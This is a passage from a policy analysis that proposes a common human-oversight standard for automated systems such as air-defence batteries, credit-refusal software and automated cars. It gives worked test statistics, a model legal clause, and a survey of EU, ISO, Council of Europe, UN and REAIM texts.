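| Competence | State. Crews catch a set share of false detections. Simulator scores. | Lender. Reviewers catch a set share of planted errors. Monthly scores. | Manufacturer and employer. Users reach a set score after the training that the instructions require. Trials, and regular tests at work. |
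| Power to intervene | State. The crew can cancel one engagement or stop all launches. Tests of the controls, including under jamming. | Lender. The reviewer can change the result without penalty. Trial overrides, followed through to the applicant's letter. | Manufacturer. The user can override the machine or bring it to a safe state. Stop tests. |
| Operating limits | Commander. Targets, area, duration and number of attacks stay within what testing covered. Orders and mission logs. | Lender. Software refuses alone only in kinds of case with a low error rate. Rechecked samples. | Manufacturer. The machine works only in conditions it was tested for. Type approval or conformity assessment. |
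| Records | State. Investigators can see who decided, when, and on what information. Logs stored outside the weapon. | Lender. An authority can see what the reviewer opened and why she decided as she did. Review logs. | Manufacturer. Investigators can tell whether the person or the machine was in control. Data recorder. |

Much of this evidence comes from tests with people, because a training certificate and a diagram of a button do not show whether anyone can use the button in time. The tests need not be very large. If 59 randomly chosen drivers all take over in time, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such drivers would.

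A pass mark needs some margin for luck. Suppose reviewers must catch 80% of errors and the lender plants 60 errors in a month. A reviewer whose true rate is exactly 80% would catch 50 or more about a third of the time, but 54 or more only about 3% of the time. So catching 54 is good evidence that she exceeds the required rate, but catching 50 (83%) is not.

### A core clause

The square brackets mark what each sector would fill in:

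1. A system may act only on [kinds of case], within limits for which [duty-holder] has tested it.
2. An overseer must be able to prevent or correct a wrong outcome before [point of no return], unless tests show that the system's unsupervised errors stay below [error ceiling].
3. An overseer satisfies paragraph 2 only if, in realistic tests, at least [P]% of comparable overseers act in time, they catch at least [D]% of the system's errors, and they prevent more harm than they cause.
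4. The overseer's decision takes effect, and nobody may penalise an overseer for making it in good faith.
5. [Duty-holder] records each intervention, keeps the records for [period], and repeats the tests after any change that could affect the results.
6. Other legal duties and rights continue to apply.

Paragraph 2 includes the exception because some systems work safely within tight limits but too fast for a person to help. Without it, organisations would add a token overseer to such systems. Paragraph 6 prevents the exception from overriding existing rights, so a lender with excellent test results would still have to provide the human review that Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees an applicant.

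### The clause applied to the three cases

For illustration, let P be 95 and D be 80 in every sector. The other values differ:

| Blank | Air-defence battery | Credit refusal | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | State | Lender | Manufacturer |
| Point of no return | Last moment to abort the interception | End of the period for contesting the refusal | Last moment to brake or steer clear |
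| Error ceiling | One wrong launch in 10,000 days of automatic fire | One wrong refusal in 100 | No more crashes than a careful, competent driver would have |

The battery on the open sea fails the overseer test because hardly any crew could judge an unknown object in 7.6 seconds. It still qualifies for the exception because its expected rate was one wrong launch in 100,000 days, a tenth of the ceiling. This holds only if the state has evidence that the software misidentifies no more than one airliner in 10,000, and getting that evidence takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

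Under the busy air route, the same battery exceeds the ceiling by a factor of 480. Restricting automatic fire to fast objects would leave the crew 59 seconds for slow ones, which might be enough. But the Patriot operators who shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, so the state would have to show that its crews do better.

The lender fails the standard if its reviewer has 90 seconds per file, because a proper review takes six minutes. It also fails if it lets the software refuse everyone by itself and 4% of those refusals are wrong. It could pass by giving the reviewer the 60 files with incomplete matches and letting the software refuse the other 240, if a recheck of 300 such refusals found no mistakes. Paragraph 4 might not stop the lender from demanding a ten-minute justification for every override, but a drop in the reviewer's scores would probably reveal the effect.

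In one of the studies of drivers who were reading, older people took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over the car, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times followed a normal curve, 95% of these drivers would respond within about 7.4 seconds. Adding the six seconds that researchers suggest for understanding the situation gives 13.4 seconds, which is longer than the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157. The car can still pass if it has somewhere safe to stop, which would not include a spot just beyond a crest.

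If a lorry's load is lying 150 metres ahead, the driver has no time to act, so the result depends on the brakes. From 130 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 111 metres to stop. On a slippery road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 181 metres and hits the load. A limit of 110 kilometres an hour in such weather would prevent the collision.

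### Drafts and declarations that already exist

The European draft prEN 18229-3 is the closest thing civilian law has to a shared standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists its contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. BSI, the British standards body, issued it as a draft on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may offer less to a lender that buys a model and hires a human reviewer.

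Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, so it does not apply to a provider that follows a draft.

Work on logging shows how European and international standards can share technical groundwork. In May, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes it as a companion to an international standard on AI logging that was then nearly complete. Smith explains that much of the technical foundation for the AI Act's standards comes from international standards work.

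The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105 (ISO/IEC, 2025) offers guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, circulated it jointly, and public comments closed in February 2026. It applies to all types of organisation, so an army could adopt it, but an inspector would have little to enforce because it is guidance.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only the parties. Article 8 obliges them to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. All six conditions would fit that wording, but it does not specifically require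 any of them.

The military texts are political declarations. The United States launched one in 2023, under which states should train personnel to understand a system's limitations and resist automation bias, test systems, and be able to deactivate those that behave unexpectedly. It covers much of what the table lists, but not time. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) says the declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework. The United States has since suspended its work on it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

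The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The principles from the Seoul summit, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (REAIM, 2024), call for appropriate human involvement. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 40 of the 85 states attending endorsed the concluding document (RSIS, 2026). Kenya will host another in April 2027.

| Text | Status | Legal force | Military use |
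|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once cited | Outside the AI Act it is meant to support |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft, comments closed February 2026 | Guidance | An army could adopt it |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since 2024 | Binding on its parties once in force | Excludes national defence |
| US-led declaration | Efforts suspended | Not binding | Yes |
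| REAIM documents | Latest from February 2026 | Not binding | Yes |
| UN expert report | Adopted September 2026 | Not binding | Only lethal autonomous weapon systems |

No text in the table both binds states and covers military use.

A broader United Nations process might eventually fill part of this gap. States held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and Just Security reports that most wanted a permanent forum. The United States voted against holding the exchanges and did not attend. Russia also voted against them but attended, and insisted that any forum work by consensus.

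### Military and dual-use systems

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The preamble's two reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU's treaties, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. Because the first reason concerns who may legislate, an EU law that required the air-defence crew to pass a test could face a legal challenge even if every member state thought the test was sensible.

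The exclusion depends on purpose, which is awkward for dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company makes software that matches faces from a drone's camera against a watch list. The preamble leads to different results depending on how the software changes hands:

- If the company sells it to both the police and the army, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains outside it.
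- If the company sells it only to the police and an army later adopts it, the army's use is outside the Act, even if nobody changes a line of code.
- If the company builds it only for the army and the army lends it to the police, the Act applies to the police use, and the police must make sure that the software complies.

In the first case, the army gets a product with an override, instructions and test results because civilian law required them. But the Act does not then require anyone to assign trained overseers, and tests at an airport are weak evidence of accuracy in a city under bombardment. The third case may be the hardest in practice, because the police would need technical documents that the developer never wrote for civilian regulators and that the army may have classified.

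Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, argues that dual-use technology blurs the line between rules for war and rules for peace. In her view, the debates about both start from the same two ideas, that some uses are unacceptable and that people cannot delegate responsibility to a machine. A common standard would be most useful in dual-use cases, because the software and its users stay much the same when the applicable law changes.

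### Arguments for and against a common standard

People's attention and reaction times are similar whether they are monitoring loan decisions, roads or radar. If researchers find that planted errors keep airport screeners alert, an army should be able to use that finding without repeating the research. The sectors also buy similar technology, sometimes from the same companies. A defence ministry could cite a standard in a purchase contract instead of negotiating every test anew, which would most help small countries without their own test centres. Liu and Xu also treat meaningful human control as one principle for all kinds of AI, combining understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility.

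The sectors differ more in their aims than in their technology, however. Data protection law gives a loan applicant a hearing partly for her own sake, regardless of its effect on the lender's error rate. Humanitarian law permits an attack that is expected to kill civilians if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Product safety law does not let a manufacturer weigh a pedestrian's death against a benefit of that kind. The error ceilings in the clause are therefore not comparable across sectors, and an arms company should not be able to advertise a missile as meeting "the same standard" as a family car.

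The duty-holders also differ. Kowalczewska notes that the weapons debate places more emphasis on oversight by commanders, while the AI Act places more on providers. A common clause could leave the duty-holder blank for each field to fill in, but this would not help when control is split, for example when a manufacturer sets the default and a commander has ten minutes to change it.

Vagueness is a more serious objection. Liu and Xu report that the term "meaningful human control" is still too unclear to use directly in legislation. Kowalczewska cites a similar criticism of the AI Act, that it sets out oversight procedures but gives little guidance on whether the oversight works. The UN definition of autonomous weapons passed by consensus, but Sari expects the questions it leaves open to return in any negotiations (EJIL: Talk!). A clause with blanks could hide disagreement in the same way, since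 a state could sign it and set D at 5%. Publishing the values would at least make the disagreement visible.

Governments also disagree about who should set the details. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia wants each state to choose the forms and methods of human control. The core clause goes partway by letting each sector set its own values, but it still requires everyone to test, which Russia would probably oppose. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" and interpretations could undermine the application of international law.

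In another United Nations transcript, Turkey holds that the 2026 report sets no new legal standard. The ICRC doesn't regard control over a weapon's effects as a new rule either, but it concludes from existing law that the draft's control measures were already a minimum, all of them required even if the details vary (United Nations transcript). Turkey and the ICRC therefore disagree mainly about how much existing law requires. Bangladesh feared that the draft's permissive wording would make safeguards optional.

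The ICRC's approach suits a common standard better than Turkey's, because no one can breach a standard whose requirements are all optional. Like the ICRC's approach, the core clause makes every paragraph compulsory but does not specify numbers.

### Three designs

**One binding rule.** States could put the same clause into a weapons treaty, EU law and the UN vehicle regulations. Courts could then enforce it, and a judgment about overseers in one sector would help courts interpret the clause in the others. But the EU has limited power over its members' armed forces, and any one government can block a weapons protocol in Geneva. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) gives 2028 as the target for developing rules there. Wording accepted in all three processes would probably be too weak to test. Human Rights Watch considers the September report a sufficient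 basis for negotiating a weapons treaty, and that is a more realistic aim than a treaty that also covers loan decisions.

Under a shared technical standard, each law would keep its own duty-holder and values but cite the same document for the methods. EU product law already works this way, and an army could cite the standard in contracts or in its legal reviews of new weapons without waiting for a treaty.

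How many errors an overseer may miss is partly a political question, but standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many of them from industry. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised concerns about the transparency of the European standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee for the AI Act. Legislators could set the permitted number of missed errors in law and leave only the methods to the committee. Access to standards is also a problem, since the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 alone costs €74.40. In 2024 the CJEU held that the Commission had wrongly refused public access to four harmonised standards, a ruling that may make European standards easier to obtain.

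A common test method would specify how to choose realistic cases, how many errors to plant and how to time the overseers. Every test would report the share of overseers who acted in time, the share of errors they caught and the share of correct outputs they overturned. The method would set no pass mark, so Turkey's objection to new legal standards would hardly apply.

There seems to be some demand for a common standard. At the preparatory meeting, the United States proposed technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India also wanted states to compare practice (United Nations transcript). France listed testing and evaluation among the subjects experts still had to discuss.

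A voluntary test has several weaknesses. Armies would classify poor results, and probably good ones too, because an enemy could exploit a published error rate. Crews and clerks might learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. The test also cannot measure whether a rejected applicant got a fair hearing.

Even so, the test method is the best place to start, because the other two designs depend on numbers that hardly anyone has collected. Nobody can sensibly set D at 80% for an air-defence crew without knowing whether good crews score 50% or 95%. A pilot could be fairly cheap if one research team ran a set of loan files, a driving simulator and an air-defence simulator, and scored all three in the same way.
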